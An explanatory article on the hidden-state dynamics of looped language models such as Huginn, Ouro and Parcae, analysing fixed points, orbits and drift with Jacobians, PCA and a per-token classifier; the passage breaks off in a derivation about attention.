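# Hidden-state paths in looped language models: fixed points, orbits and drift

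## Looped language models as repeated maps

A looped (or recurrent-depth) language model is a transformer that applies one block of layers, with the same weights, several times before it predicts the next token. Each pass through the block, called a recurrence or iteration, takes the output of the previous pass as its input. The model can therefore use more computation per prediction without storing more parameters, whereas an ordinary transformer sends its data once through a stack of different layers. The hidden state consists of the vectors, one per token, that the block reads and rewrites.

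Because the weights are the same at every recurrence, a looped language model repeatedly applies one function to its own output. The hidden state could settle at a fixed point, where further recurrences change nothing, keep circling in an orbit, or drift in one direction. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) reported examples of all three in their looped model Huginn.

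Huginn's performance depends a good deal on its recurrences. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, it got none right with one recurrence and about 35% with 32, by the stricter of two scoring rules. It is much less clear which features of the path contribute to that improvement and which are just typical of repeated functions.

### How Huginn computes a prediction

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. Its layers are divided into a two-layer prelude, a four-layer core block that loops, and a two-layer coda. Given a text x, the computation runs as follows.

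1. The prelude P turns the tokens into vectors, e = P(x). This happens once.
2. The program draws a starting state s₀ at random from a normal distribution. Like every later state, it has 5,280 numbers for each token.
3. The core block R computes sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r, where r is the number of recurrences.
4. The coda C turns the last state into probabilities for the next token, p = C(sᵣ).

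The embedded text e enters the block at every recurrence, which is called input injection. Without it, the text could affect the outcome only through the starting state. Inside R, a learned matrix maps the concatenated old state and e from 10,560 numbers per token to 5,280. Four transformer layers follow, and then a normalisation step rescales each token's vector to a standard size, up to learned weights, so a path in Huginn cannot grow without bound. Geiping and colleagues took both the injection and the random start from earlier work on iterated networks, which had found that they stabilise the loop and encourage it to settle into a state that does not depend on the start.

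The number of recurrences, r, can vary without changing the architecture. During training, the researchers drew r at random from a distribution with a mean of 32, where most values are below the mean and a few are far above it. With 32 recurrences, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. The training loss is based on the prediction after the last recurrence and has no term that favors settling of the state.

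A token's path, or trajectory, is its sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sᵣ, with one point per recurrence. It does not include the states between the block's four layers.

### Four models

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared Huginn with three other looped models with rather different architectures. The second-to-last column shows how many layers a token passes through at the listed number of recurrences.

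| Model | Parameters | Prelude, looped and coda layers | Recurrences in training | Layers passed | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | 132 | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | 200 | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | 96 | no |
| Parcae 770M | 0.77 billion | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | 60 | yes |

The retrofitted Llama is based on Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. McLeish and colleagues added the loop after the model's original training, so its layers had already been trained to work in a fixed order.

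Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), differs from the other models here. It loops its entire stack of 24 layers, starting from the embedded text, which is not fed in again. Zhu, Wang and colleagues began training with eight recurrences, saw sudden jumps in the loss, and reduced the number to four after the first three trillion tokens. Their pre-training loss includes a prediction after every recurrence, which pushes each state along the path towards a form that the output layer can decode, whereas Huginn's training does this only for the final state.

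Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, designed their model around the stability of the loop. They write a recurrence as

sᵢ = A sᵢ₋₁ + B e + N(sᵢ₋₁, e),

where the matrix A carries over part of the old state, B brings in the text, and N stands for everything non-linear, chiefly attention and the feed-forward layers. Parcae's construction keeps A from amplifying the state.

Blayney and colleagues ran all four models for 128 recurrences to see where their hidden states end up. That is four times the average training depth for Huginn, 16 times for Parcae and 32 times for Ouro. Ouro normally runs for only four recurrences, so a path this long describes its weights as a mathematical object more than its behavior in normal use.

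### Fixed points, and what happens near them

A fixed point is a state s* that the block maps to itself, so that R(e, s*) = s*. Once a model reaches a fixed point, further loops leave its state unchanged. Other states may or may not approach the fixed point, as a function of a single number can illustrate.

The map f(s) = 0.5s + 3 has a fixed point at 6, since half of 6 plus 3 is 6. Starting from 0, the iteration gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. The distance to 6 halves at each step because the slope is 0.5. With the same fixed point but a slope of −0.5, the state would alternate between the two sides of 6 while getting closer to it, and with a slope of 2, the distance would double at each step.

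For a curved function, the slope at the fixed point plays the same role, but only for nearby states. The function f(s) = s² has two fixed points, 0 and 1, with slopes 0 and 2. Starting from 0.9, the iteration gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and continues towards 0. Starting from 1.1, it gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and grows without limit. So nearby states can move away from a fixed point, and where they end up can depend on where they start. (Geiping and colleagues restarted Huginn from several random states and saw the same kinds of path each time, a property called path independence.) Some functions, such as f(s) = s + 1, have no fixed point, and here the state increases by 1 at every step.

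A hidden state holds thousands of numbers, so one slope is not enough. The Jacobian, J, is a table of all the slopes. Its entry in row a and column b is the rate at which the a-th number of the new state changes as the b-th number of the old state changes. If d is a small displacement from the fixed point, one recurrence turns it into approximately Jd, and n recurrences turn it into approximately Jⁿd.

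If Jv = λv for some direction v and some number λ, then v is an eigenvector of J and λ is its eigenvalue. J multiplies a displacement along v by λ, so n recurrences multiply it by λⁿ, and λ plays the same role as the slope in the examples above. Eigenvalues can also be complex, and because the entries of J are real numbers, complex eigenvalues come in pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which J both scales and rotates the displacement. The absolute value of λ gives the scaling, and its angle in the complex plane gives the rotation.

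The spectral radius ρ(J) is the largest absolute value of J's eigenvalues. If it is below 1, every small displacement eventually dies out. If it is above 1, small displacements grow in at least one direction. If it is exactly 1, the approximation by J is not enough to determine stability. Prairie and colleagues give the corresponding textbook classification of purely linear systems as stable, marginally stable (oscillating) or unstable.

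If the spectral radius is below 1, displacements shrink in the end, but they can grow at first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, but it takes the displacement (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. The displacement takes about eight steps to become shorter than it was at the start. The largest stretch a matrix can produce in one step is its spectral norm, not its spectral radius. Prairie and colleagues describe their constraint as one on the spectral norm, though their stability condition concerns the spectral radius. The two are equal for the matrix A in Parcae because it is diagonal.

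The Jacobian of Parcae's update is A plus the derivative of the non-linear part N, so its spectral radius can differ from that of A. In one dimension, A = 1 alone would preserve every displacement forever, but if N has slope −0.5, the total slope is 0.5 and the state settles.

A looped model can have a small Jacobian and gain nothing from looping. In one of two failed attempts to train Huginn, the core block's output stopped depending on the incoming state, and the model predicted equally well with 1 recurrence and with 32. The Jacobian of such a block is close to zero, so the state reaches its fixed point immediately.

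### A spiral in two dimensions

Suppose now that the displacement lies in a plane, and that each recurrence multiplies its length by ρ and turns it by an angle ω. The Jacobian is then the matrix with rows (ρ cos ω, −ρ sin ω) and (ρ sin ω, ρ cos ω). Its eigenvalues are ρ(cos ω + i sin ω) and ρ(cos ω − i sin ω), and both have absolute value ρ, so the factor ρ is also the spectral radius. With ω = 30° the state completes a turn in 12 recurrences. The share of the original distance that remains depends on ρ alone:

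| ρ | After 8 recurrences | After 32 | After 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43% | 3.4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 72.5% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 108% | 137% | 357% |

At 0.9, the path loses 72% of its distance from the fixed point in a single turn and looks like a hook curling into a point. At 0.99, it loses 11% per turn. It goes round two and two-thirds times in 32 recurrences, and anyone looking at the plot would probably call it an orbit, but its distance would fall below 1% of the starting value after 459 recurrences. At exactly 1, the path is a circle whose radius is the starting distance. A short run easily distinguishes 0.9 from the other two values, but is much worse at distinguishing 0.99, where the state eventually settles, from 1, where it never does.

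Longer runs help, but only to a point. Geiping et al. and Blayney et al. both use the state after 128 recurrences to approximate the limit, and plot the distance from earlier states to it. For a spiral with ρ = 0.99, that state is still 28% of the starting distance from the limit. The plotted distance also falls to zero at recurrence 128 for every path, including circles, because it is the distance from that state to itself, so only the shape of the curve before that point can be evidence of convergence.

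A slow approach to a fixed point looks like a slide when the state doesn't turn. If the eigenvalue is a real number, 0.99, and the fixed point is 100 units away, the first recurrence moves the state by 1 unit and the 32nd moves it by 0.73 units in the same direction. On a plot this looks like steady motion in a straight line, with little sign that it will stop. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the first step covers 10 units and the 32nd covers 0.38, so the slowdown is obvious. An eigenvalue near −1 is equivalent to a turn of 180° at each recurrence, so the state alternates between two sides of the fixed point.

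The hidden state of a real model has thousands of directions, each with its own rate, and displacements along the fast ones soon become negligible. A displacement with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to less than a billionth of its size in 32 recurrences, while one with eigenvalue 0.99 keeps most of its size. Late in a run, the path therefore lies almost entirely along the slowest directions. It is nearly a straight line if the slowest eigenvalue is real, and nearly a flat spiral if the slowest eigenvalues are a complex pair. An ordinary linear iteration in 5,280 dimensions also produces these shapes, so they don't require a special mechanism built by training.

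### Tokens that move together

In a transformer, attention lets each token's update depend on the vectors of other tokens, so the recurrence acts on the whole text at once, whereas the examples so far treat the state as a single point moving by itself. For 100 tokens, Huginn's state has 528,000 numbers, and its full Jacobian has about 279 billion entries. The fixed point belongs to the whole sequence, because one token's vector generally won't stay fixed while the vectors it depends on are still changing. Blayney and colleagues define the fixed point as a matrix, with one row per token, that the looped block returns unchanged.

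Language models use causal attention, in which each token attends to itself and to earlier tokens but not to later ones. The first token's state therefore iterates independently of the other tokens. The second token's state depends on the first's and its own, and so on through the text. Each token's limit, where one exists, depends only on its prefix, meaning the tokens up to and including that one, so adding a sentence to the end of a prompt doesn't change the limits of the tokens before it.

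The same order appears in the Jacobian. If we divide it into blocks, one for each pair of tokens, the blocks for a later token's effect on an earlier one are all zero. The matrix is therefore block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks, which describe how each token's new state depends on its own old state. The sequence converges locally if every diagonal block has a spectral radius below 1.

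A single token's path also depends on earlier tokens, because displacements travel down the text. For two tokens with displacements d₁ and d₂, the second token's displacement after a recurrence is approximately J₂₂d₂ + J₂₁d₁, where J₂₂ is its own block of the Jacobian and J₂₁ is the block that passes on the first token's displacement. If J₂₂ has a spectral radius of 0.5, the second token would settle within a few recurrences on its own. But if the first token keeps circling, the term J₂₁d₁ displaces the second token at every recurrence, and it ends up circling at the same rate. An orbit in a plot of one token may therefore come from that token or from an earlier one that influences it, and the plot alone doesn't show which.

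Early stopping changes the coupling between tokens. Geiping and colleagues also tested Huginn with each token halting once its prediction had almost stopped changing, which leaves neighbouring tokens at different depths. A later token that runs for longer reads the last available state of each earlier token, and those states stay frozen for the rest of its recurrences. The frozen states determine the point it approaches, which matches the fixed point of the full sequence only if the earlier tokens had converged.

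## The three paths reported in Huginn, and how often they occur

The first evidence for three kinds of path came from Geiping and colleagues' plots of Huginn's hidden states on a few prompts, mainly a mathematics question, a trivia question and a request for help with making a bomb. Blayney and colleagues later ran a classifier over every token in the GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), the hidden state did not settle for about one token in 5,000.

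The two results conflict less than they seem to because the two groups were partly measuring different things. A plot can show a circle of any size, but the classifier counts small circles as fixed points.

### Distance from the last state

Geiping and colleagues first plotted the distance from each state sᵢ to the state after 128 recurrences, ‖sᵢ − s₁₂₈‖, as a grid of colors with one row per token and one column per recurrence. In their main example, the user asks for help making a bomb from household items and adds that someone at school "really wronged" them.

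The distance shrank at very different rates along this message. It shrank slowly at the start of the model's reply and especially slowly on "really wronged". The three dots at the end of the message are identical tokens but behaved differently from one another, so the rate depends on the context as well as on the token. On "school" the distance rose and fell instead of shrinking steadily, which was the first hint of an orbit.

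Geiping and colleagues were surprised that tokens differed, because every token in a training sequence went through the same number of recurrences. They say the model "deliberated" more on the slow tokens. The distances support only the weaker claim that these tokens are slow, because a spectral radius close to 1 or an earlier token whose state is still moving would also slow a token down, without anything like deliberation.

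### Six components out of 5,280

A distance is a single number, so it can't show whether a state is circling, swinging back and forth or doing something more complicated. To see the shape of the path, Geiping and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for reducing data with many dimensions to a few. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance (Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*).

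In symbols, let x₁, …, x_N be the data points and x̄ their mean. The components w₁, w₂, … are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

(1/N) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ,

in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The position of a state s along component k is the single number wₖ · (s − x̄).

Geiping and colleagues pooled the paths of all tokens in a conversation and computed one set of components from all the points. A conversation of 100 tokens with 128 recurrences would give 12,800 points. They then drew the paths of selected tokens in three panels, which plot the first component against the second, the third against the fourth, and the fifth against the sixth. Each path changes from dark at the first recurrences to bright at the last, and a red mark shows its center of mass.

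Pooling gives every token the same axes, so a reader can compare tokens. But the leading components then capture whatever varies most across the whole conversation, which may not be the motion of any one token. For Huginn, the first two components clearly separated the system prompt tokens from the rest, and the swirls on the mathematics question appeared only after zooming in.

Many tokens converged to a point in these plots. Geiping and colleagues give the example of the tokens inside the name "Goethe" in the trivia question about *Faust*. The best-known exception is the token "3" in a GSM8K question about Claire, who makes a 3-egg omelet every morning. Its state soon began to circle in all three panels. Geiping and colleagues write that they often saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of a response.

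The example of a slider is the token "wrong" in the bomb request, whose state kept moving noticeably in one direction. It is one of the tokens whose distance to the last state shrank slowly, so both the plot and the grid show that it was still moving late in the run.

A single rotation can produce a loop in all three panels. If a flat circle lies at an angle to the axes, its projection onto each pair of axes is an ellipse, much as a tilted coin can cast an oval shadow on the floor and on two walls. Different frequencies in different panels would be evidence of something more complicated than a single rotation.

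The plots from several random starting states show up to five paths per token, and some cover the first 40 components instead of six. Each token's paths quickly converged to the same fixed point or orbit. The patterns therefore don't depend on one particular random start, though this doesn't show what they are for.

### Suggested uses

Geiping and colleagues proposed that orbits could serve a purpose similar to that of the periodic patterns other researchers had found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. They suggested that a slider could let the model count how many recurrences have passed. They also interpreted the plots as a sign that the model was learning to use its high-dimensional space to reason in new ways.

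Geiping and colleagues word these claims differently in different places. In the main text, they use "could" for both functions and describe their evidence as "a few qualitative examples". In a caption of the later conference version, they state without qualification that the model has learned to use such patterns for arithmetic and complicated deliberation. The claimed scope also varies. In an appendix caption in the first version, they limit the rotation to mathematical reasoning and "thinking tokens" and note that it is absent from trivia questions, while in the main text they describe orbits as extending far beyond arithmetic.

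All of this evidence is observational. The token "3" matters to the omelet problem and its state circles, but many other things could explain the circling, such as the token's position, its neighbors or the system prompt. It would be more informative to intervene, for example by holding the state at the center of its orbit for the remaining recurrences and checking whether the answer changes. Geiping and colleagues did not test their two suggestions this way.

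### A classifier for each token's path

Blayney and colleagues wanted to know how common orbits and sliders are, which requires a rule that a program can apply to every token. Their classifier doesn't use principal components. For each token, it starts from the cosine similarity between each state and the last one,

cᵢ = (sᵢ · s₁₂₈) / (‖sᵢ‖ ‖s₁₂₈‖).

The similarity is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For Huginn and the retrofitted Llama, Blayney and colleagues computed it from the output of the last looped layer, once per recurrence. The classifier takes the last n of these values, leaving out the final one, which is always 1.

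1. It fits a straight line to the n values by least squares and subtracts it, so that a steady approach to the last state doesn't look like part of a wave.
2. It multiplies the remainder by a Hann window, a set of weights that rise smoothly from zero to one and fall back to zero. Otherwise the abrupt ends of the series would spread the signal over many frequencies.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which writes the series as a sum of waves that complete 1, 2, 3 or more cycles within the window, and picks the strongest wave.
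4. It gives the token the first label that fits:
   - *fixed point* if at least 90% of the original similarities are 0.95 or higher;
   - *orbit* if the strongest wave measures at least 0.05 from peak to trough and completes at least two cycles;
   - *slider* if the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the window;
   - *unknown* in all other cases.

The program tests for fixed points first, then orbits, then sliders, and assigns the first label that fits. It labels a series that swings five times between 0.8 and 1 as an orbit, but one that swings five times between 0.97 and 1 as a fixed point. A path that drifts and circles at once counts as an orbit.

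### The counts

Blayney and colleagues applied the classifier to the GSM8K test set under four conditions. The first had no system prompt. The second used the long "persona" prompt from Geiping and colleagues' orbit plots, which introduces the model as Huginn, an assistant that embodies careful thought, and lists qualities such as methodical reasoning and mathematical expertise. The third kept the length of the persona prompt but replaced every token with a padding token, normally used as filler. The fourth used a one-sentence prompt about helping users with mathematical reasoning, which Geiping and colleagues had used when they scored Huginn on GSM8K.

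The first table gives the percentage of tokens with each label. The column "not fixed" combines the three that follow it.

| Model | System prompt | Not fixed | Orbit | Slider | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Long persona | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Huginn | Padding, same length | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Huginn | None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Huginn | Short mathematics prompt | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
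| Retrofitted Llama | Any of the four | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second table gives the percentage of questions in which at least one token has the label. The numbers in brackets are question counts, calculated from the percentages and the test set's total of 1,319 questions.

| Model | System prompt | Not fixed | Orbit | Slider | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Long persona | 2.81 (37) | 2.50 (33) | 0.15 (2) | 1.06 (14) |
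| Huginn | Padding, same length | 0.83 (11) | 0.23 (3) | 0.61 (8) | 0.15 (2) |
| Huginn | None | 0.76 (10) | 0.53 (7) | 0.15 (2) | 0.08 (1) |
| Huginn | Short mathematics prompt | 0.45 (6) | 0.38 (5) | 0.08 (1) | 0.00 (0) |
| Retrofitted Llama | None | 0.08 (1) | 0.08 (1) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) |
| Retrofitted Llama | Any of the other three | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) |

The label counts in a row can add up to more than the "not fixed" count, because one question can contain tokens with different labels. With the persona prompt, the label counts of 33, 2 and 14 add up to 49, but only 37 questions had a token that was not fixed.

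By either measure, orbits and sliders are rare. Sliders are the rarer of the two in most conditions, appearing on two of 1,319 questions with the persona prompt and two without a prompt. If Huginn generally used sliders to count its recurrences, we would expect them on far more questions, unless the slides are too small for the classifier to detect. The retrofitted Llama showed an orbit on only one question. Its largest oscillation mixed several frequencies, so it wasn't a clean circle.

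The short mathematics prompt was also used for the benchmark, where Huginn's score of about 35% amounts to some 460 correct answers. With that prompt, the classifier found orbits in only five questions, so large orbits on the question's tokens can't be necessary for most of the correct answers. However, the two measurements did not use identical text, because the benchmark run also gave the model eight worked examples and let it write out its reasoning.

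The second table also covers only the tokens of the question, so it leaves out the start of the model's reply, where Geiping and colleagues saw slow convergence. The tables can't be used to test the contrast between mathematics and trivia either, because all of the text comes from GSM8K.

### The effect of the persona prompt

The persona prompt raised the share of tokens that didn't settle from 0.02% to 0.14%, a five- to tenfold increase after allowing for rounding. The number of affected questions rose less, from 10 to 37, so each affected question must contain more such tokens on average. If these questions are about as long as the others, roughly 5% of their tokens failed to settle with the persona prompt, compared with 2 or 3% without it. Several orbits in one question may not be independent, because one circling token can, through attention, keep later tokens circling.

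The padded prompt shows how much of this comes from length alone. With padding, 11 questions had a token that didn't settle, about the same as the 10 without a prompt. Padding produced sliders in eight questions and orbits in three, while the persona prompt produced sliders in two and orbits in 33. Blayney and colleagues conclude that the persona prompt's effect is not due purely to its length.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't establish which feature of the persona matters. A long run of one repeated filler token is odd input for a language model. Ordinary prose of the same length, such as a weather report, would show whether the talk of careful deliberation encourages orbits or whether any long and varied text does. The short mathematics prompt also asks for help with reasoning, and it was associated with fewer orbits than no prompt, although the difference is only two questions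 (five versus seven).

So the original plots were made under the condition that produced the most orbits of the four Blayney and colleagues tried. Even there, the classifier found an orbit in only one GSM8K question out of 40, or 2.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the remark by Geiping and colleagues that they often saw orbits on certain words, unless they looked through many conversations or many of the orbits they saw were too small for the classifier to detect.

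### Inside the loop

The tables leave out the states between Huginn's four looped layers, but Blayney and colleagues redrew the plots for the omelet question to show them. Where the state after the whole block circled, the states after the intermediate layers did too.

They then classified every layer's path on all GSM8K test questions and calculated how likely a token with one label at one layer was to have each of the other labels at another. No token had an orbit at one layer and a slider at another. But tokens with an orbit at one layer often had a fixed point at another, and so did tokens with a slider.

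Two things could explain why a token's path is labelled fixed at one layer and orbiting at the next. First, an earlier token that is still moving can, through attention, keep this token's output circling after its own input has stopped changing. If all of the layer's inputs stopped changing, its output would stop too, because its weights are the same at every recurrence. Second, the same motion may be just small enough to count as fixed at one layer and just too large at the next. In that case, some labels would depend more on the threshold than on the path.

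Tokens labeled "unknown" often had an orbit at another layer, and Blayney and colleagues suspect that the classifier misses some orbits here. One possible reason is the Fourier step. When the true frequency falls halfway between two frequencies that the transform can represent, a Hann window makes the strongest wave look up to 15% smaller than it is. A token whose swing was slightly above the threshold of 0.05 would then fail the orbit test and, if it also had no upward trend, be labeled "unknown".

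### How large a circle passes as a fixed point

Blayney and colleagues caution that the percentages change significantly with the classifier's settings. They had no external standard for what counts as an orbit, so they adjusted the settings by hand until the labels matched what they saw in the paths and the similarity curves. Across the settings they tried, non-settling tokens remained rare, and the persona prompt still made them more common. The tables give results for only one setting.

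To see what that setting means for a simple orbit, suppose the state moves on a circle of radius r around a mean state m of length M, and that m is perpendicular to the plane of the circle. All states on the circle then have the same length, √(M² + r²). The circle is therefore a reasonable model for Huginn, which normalises its states after every recurrence.

If Δ is the angle around the circle between a state and the last state, the dot product of the two is M² + r² cos Δ, and their cosine similarity is

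c = (M² + r² cos Δ) / (M² + r²).

The lowest value occurs on the opposite side of the circle, where cos Δ = −1. With q = r/M, it is (1 − q²)/(1 + q²). Every state on the circle passes the test for a fixed point if

(1 − q²)/(1 + q²) ≥ 0.95, so q² ≤ 0.05/1.95 ≈ 0.0256, and q ≤ 0.16.

A perfect circle that never shrinks can therefore have a radius of up to 16% of the mean state's length and still count as a fixed point. The classifier needs only 90% of the states to pass, which raises the limit slightly, to about 16.2%. It labels a circle with a 10% radius a "fixed point" because the similarity never falls below 0.98. With a 30% radius, the similarity swings between 0.83 and 1, and the classifier labels the path an "orbit" if the state goes round at least twice within the window.

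The orbit test has nearly the same limit. The similarity varies by 2q²/(1 + q²) from peak to trough, which reaches 0.05 at the same 16%. So for circles of this kind, the tables effectively count those with a radius above 16% of the mean state.

A slowly drifting path can also be labelled a "fixed point". A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°. A path that turns steadily in one direction keeps the label unless more than a tenth of its states lie more than 18° from the last one, which requires a turn of about 20° over the window. If the window covered 64 recurrences, for example, a path drifting by 0.3° per recurrence would still be labelled a fixed point.

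A 16% circle accounts for only 2.5% of the state's squared length, but whether that is small depends on what the state contains. If much of the mean state is common to all tokens, the differences between tokens are only a modest part of the state, and a circle of this size could move one token's state a good part of the way towards another's.

The tests can also make the opposite error and label a path that would eventually settle as an orbit or a slider. The test for orbits requires two cycles within the window, but it doesn't show whether the circling would eventually stop. The slow spiral with ρ = 0.99 can therefore count as an orbit if it starts wide enough, and a slow straight approach to a fixed point can count as a slider. The tables count tokens that still move a long way late in a run of 128 recurrences, and give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number that never settle.

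Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length. This matters little for Huginn because of the normalisation. The retrofitted Llama has no such step after its loop, so its state could in principle keep growing or shrinking along one direction and still have a cosine of 1 with the last state. Blayney and colleagues also measured distances between states for both models, and on average these fell quickly towards zero. Large movements that cosine similarity doesn't detect are therefore unlikely for most tokens in either model, but an average over many tokens can't rule them out for a small minority.

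The distribution of radii would help show how common orbits are. If most tokens kept circling at, say, 5% of the mean state, then orbits would be common but small, and Geiping and colleagues would be right to see them often. If the distances for nearly all tokens fell to rounding error, then orbits would be rare at any size. The published tables don't separate these cases, but counts at thresholds of 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 would.

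### What a plot of principal components can hide

A PCA plot has the opposite weakness from the classifier, because it can make a small motion look large. The axes usually stretch to fit the path, so a circle with a radius of 1% of the mean state's size looks the same as one with a radius of 50%. A reader can tell them apart only by comparing the numbers on the axes with the size of the whole state. The plot doesn't show the size of the mean state, because PCA subtracts the average of all points before computing directions.

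PCA can also produce waves from data that contain none. Shinn described these "phantom oscillations" in 2023, and Dyer and Kording discuss his result as a warning about simple-looking pictures of neuroscience data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of what neural networks learn from nuclear physics data, lists three causes: noise, smoothness across a continuum such as time or space, and small shifts between observations. At least the second plausibly applies to hidden states, since the path of a slowly converging token changes smoothly from one recurrence to the next.

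A path that never turns back is enough to produce the effect. Suppose that each of n steps has the same length and is perpendicular to all earlier steps. A space with 5,280 dimensions can easily hold 128 such steps. The state moves further from its start with every step. Yet if we apply PCA to this path, the position along component k follows the curve cos(πki/n), where i is the number of the step. The first component completes half a cycle over the run, the second completes one, and the third completes one and a half.

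This path looks like an arch when the first component is plotted against the second. Plotting the third against the fourth gives a curve that crosses itself three times, which a viewer could easily mistake for an orbit. PCA creates the loops because it represents a long smooth path using a few perpendicular directions.

In phantom oscillations, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* explains, each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more of the variance. A real rotation in a plane instead gives two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. Changing the length of the run also helps tell them apart. In the example above, the third component completes one and a half cycles whether the run has 64 steps or 128, while a state that really turns by 30° per recurrence completes twice as many cycles when the run is twice as long.

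These warnings apply to PCA in general. Neither Dyer and Kording nor *From Neurons to Neutrons* shows that the orbits in Huginn are phantoms. The example also doesn't apply exactly, because Geiping and colleagues computed their components from all tokens in a conversation, not from one path. The match between several random starts makes noise from the starting state an unlikely cause, but a smooth drift shared by all the runs would produce the same phantom each time.

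The Fourier test of Blayney and colleagues answers part of this objection by showing that at least some of Huginn's oscillations are real. It uses similarities between complete states, with all 5,280 dimensions, so PCA can't have introduced the waves. The classifier labels a token "orbit" only if its state repeatedly moves towards its final direction and away again by a substantial amount. In the example of the path that never turns back, the similarity to the last state only rises, so the classifier would detect a trend with no cycles.

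The answer is only partial because the test reduces each path to one number per recurrence. A state that swings back and forth along a line can produce the same series as one that goes round a circle, so a path labelled "orbit" repeats but may not be circular. The test is also evidence only for the tokens that pass it, which come from 33 questions with the persona prompt and seven without any prompt. Smaller swirls in a PCA plot could still be phantoms, and ruling that out requires checking their frequencies or measuring the motion in the full space.

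## Convergence: one fixed point per token and per layer

Nearly all of Huginn's tokens passed the classifier's test for a fixed point. The test does not show what happens between the layers inside the block, or how many recurrences each token needs before it settles.

### A fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues ran the models on 256 random questions from the GSM8K test set, each followed by its reference solution. They recorded the state after each looped layer and plotted its distance from the same layer's state at recurrence 128. This distance fell quickly at every layer in Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae, while Ouro's states kept drifting.

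If the block has a fixed point, every layer inside it must have one too. In a block of three layers, B₁, B₂ and B₃, we can count the injection of the text as part of B₁ because the text is the same at every recurrence. Suppose X is a fixed point of the block.

1. By definition, B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X.
2. Applying B₁ to both sides gives B₁(B₃(B₂(B₁(X)))) = B₁(X).
3. If we write Y for B₁(X), this becomes B₁(B₃(B₂(Y))) = Y. So Y is a fixed point of the loop that starts at layer 2 and comes back round through layer 1.
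4. Applying B₂ in the same way shows that Z = B₂(Y) is a fixed point of the loop that starts at layer 3. Applying B₃ then leads back to X.

The argument holds for any number of layers. At every recurrence, the state goes from X to Y to Z and back to X. Blayney and colleagues call this closed path a cyclic fixed point.

Each of these states is a fixed point of the whole loop, but usually not of any single layer. Suppose layer 1 adds 3 to a number and layer 2 halves it. Starting from 0, the number after layer 1 is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6. After layer 2 it is 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and approaches 3. In the limit the number alternates between 3 and 6, although layer 1 alone has no fixed point. A layer whose output has settled still makes the same change at every recurrence, and the rest of the loop undoes that change.

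The layers also settle at the same rate in the long run. In the example, the distance to 6 is always twice the distance to 3, and both halve at every recurrence. For a real block, let J₁, J₂ and J₃ be the Jacobians of the three layers on the tour. The loop that starts at layer 1 has the Jacobian J₃J₂J₁, and the loop that starts at layer 2 has J₁J₃J₂. These products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so displacements shrink at the same rates and rotate by the same angles in both loops. A displacement can still be larger after one layer than after another, so the same rotation can count as an orbit at one layer and as a fixed point at another.

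### A tour is not an orbit

A settled token in Huginn passes through four states per recurrence, one after each looped layer, and retraces them exactly in the next recurrence. A plot with a point for every layer shows this closed tour as a loop with four corners, so it is easy to confuse with an orbit, which also looks like a loop. A plot with one point per recurrence shows the settled token as a single dot.

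In an orbit, the state after the last layer changes from one recurrence to the next. At 30° per recurrence, a full turn takes 12 recurrences, or 48 passes through a layer in a four-layer loop. The state after each of the other layers also follows its own closed curve.

Blayney and colleagues plotted the hidden state of the last token of a short greeting after each layer of the retrofitted Llama. The state traces a loop through the layers in each recurrence, and the loops from successive recurrences lie on top of one another. By the definitions used for Huginn's plots, this token has a fixed point. Huginn's orbiting tokens on the omelet question also trace a loop through the four layers in each recurrence, but the whole loop slowly shifts in a circle from one recurrence to the next.

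### Attention settles with the state

A layer's attention pattern is a table with one row and one column per token. Each row gives the weights with which that token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. Leaving aside the rule that hides later tokens, Blayney and colleagues write the pattern as

S(X) = softmax(X M Xᵀ / √d),

where X is the layer's normalised input, M is the product of the learned query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of the queries and keys. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The matrix M is the same at every recurrence, so the pattern can change only if X does.

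The size of that change has a simple bound. Let Δ = Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁ be the change in the input from one recurrence to the next. Then

Xₜ M Xₜᵀ − Xₜ₋₁ M Xₜ₋₁ᵀ = Δ M Xₜᵀ + Xₜ₋₁ M Δᵀ.

If the norm of X never exceeds B, and κ is the norm of M, each term on the right is at most κB‖Δ‖. The softmax passes on at most half of any change in its input, so

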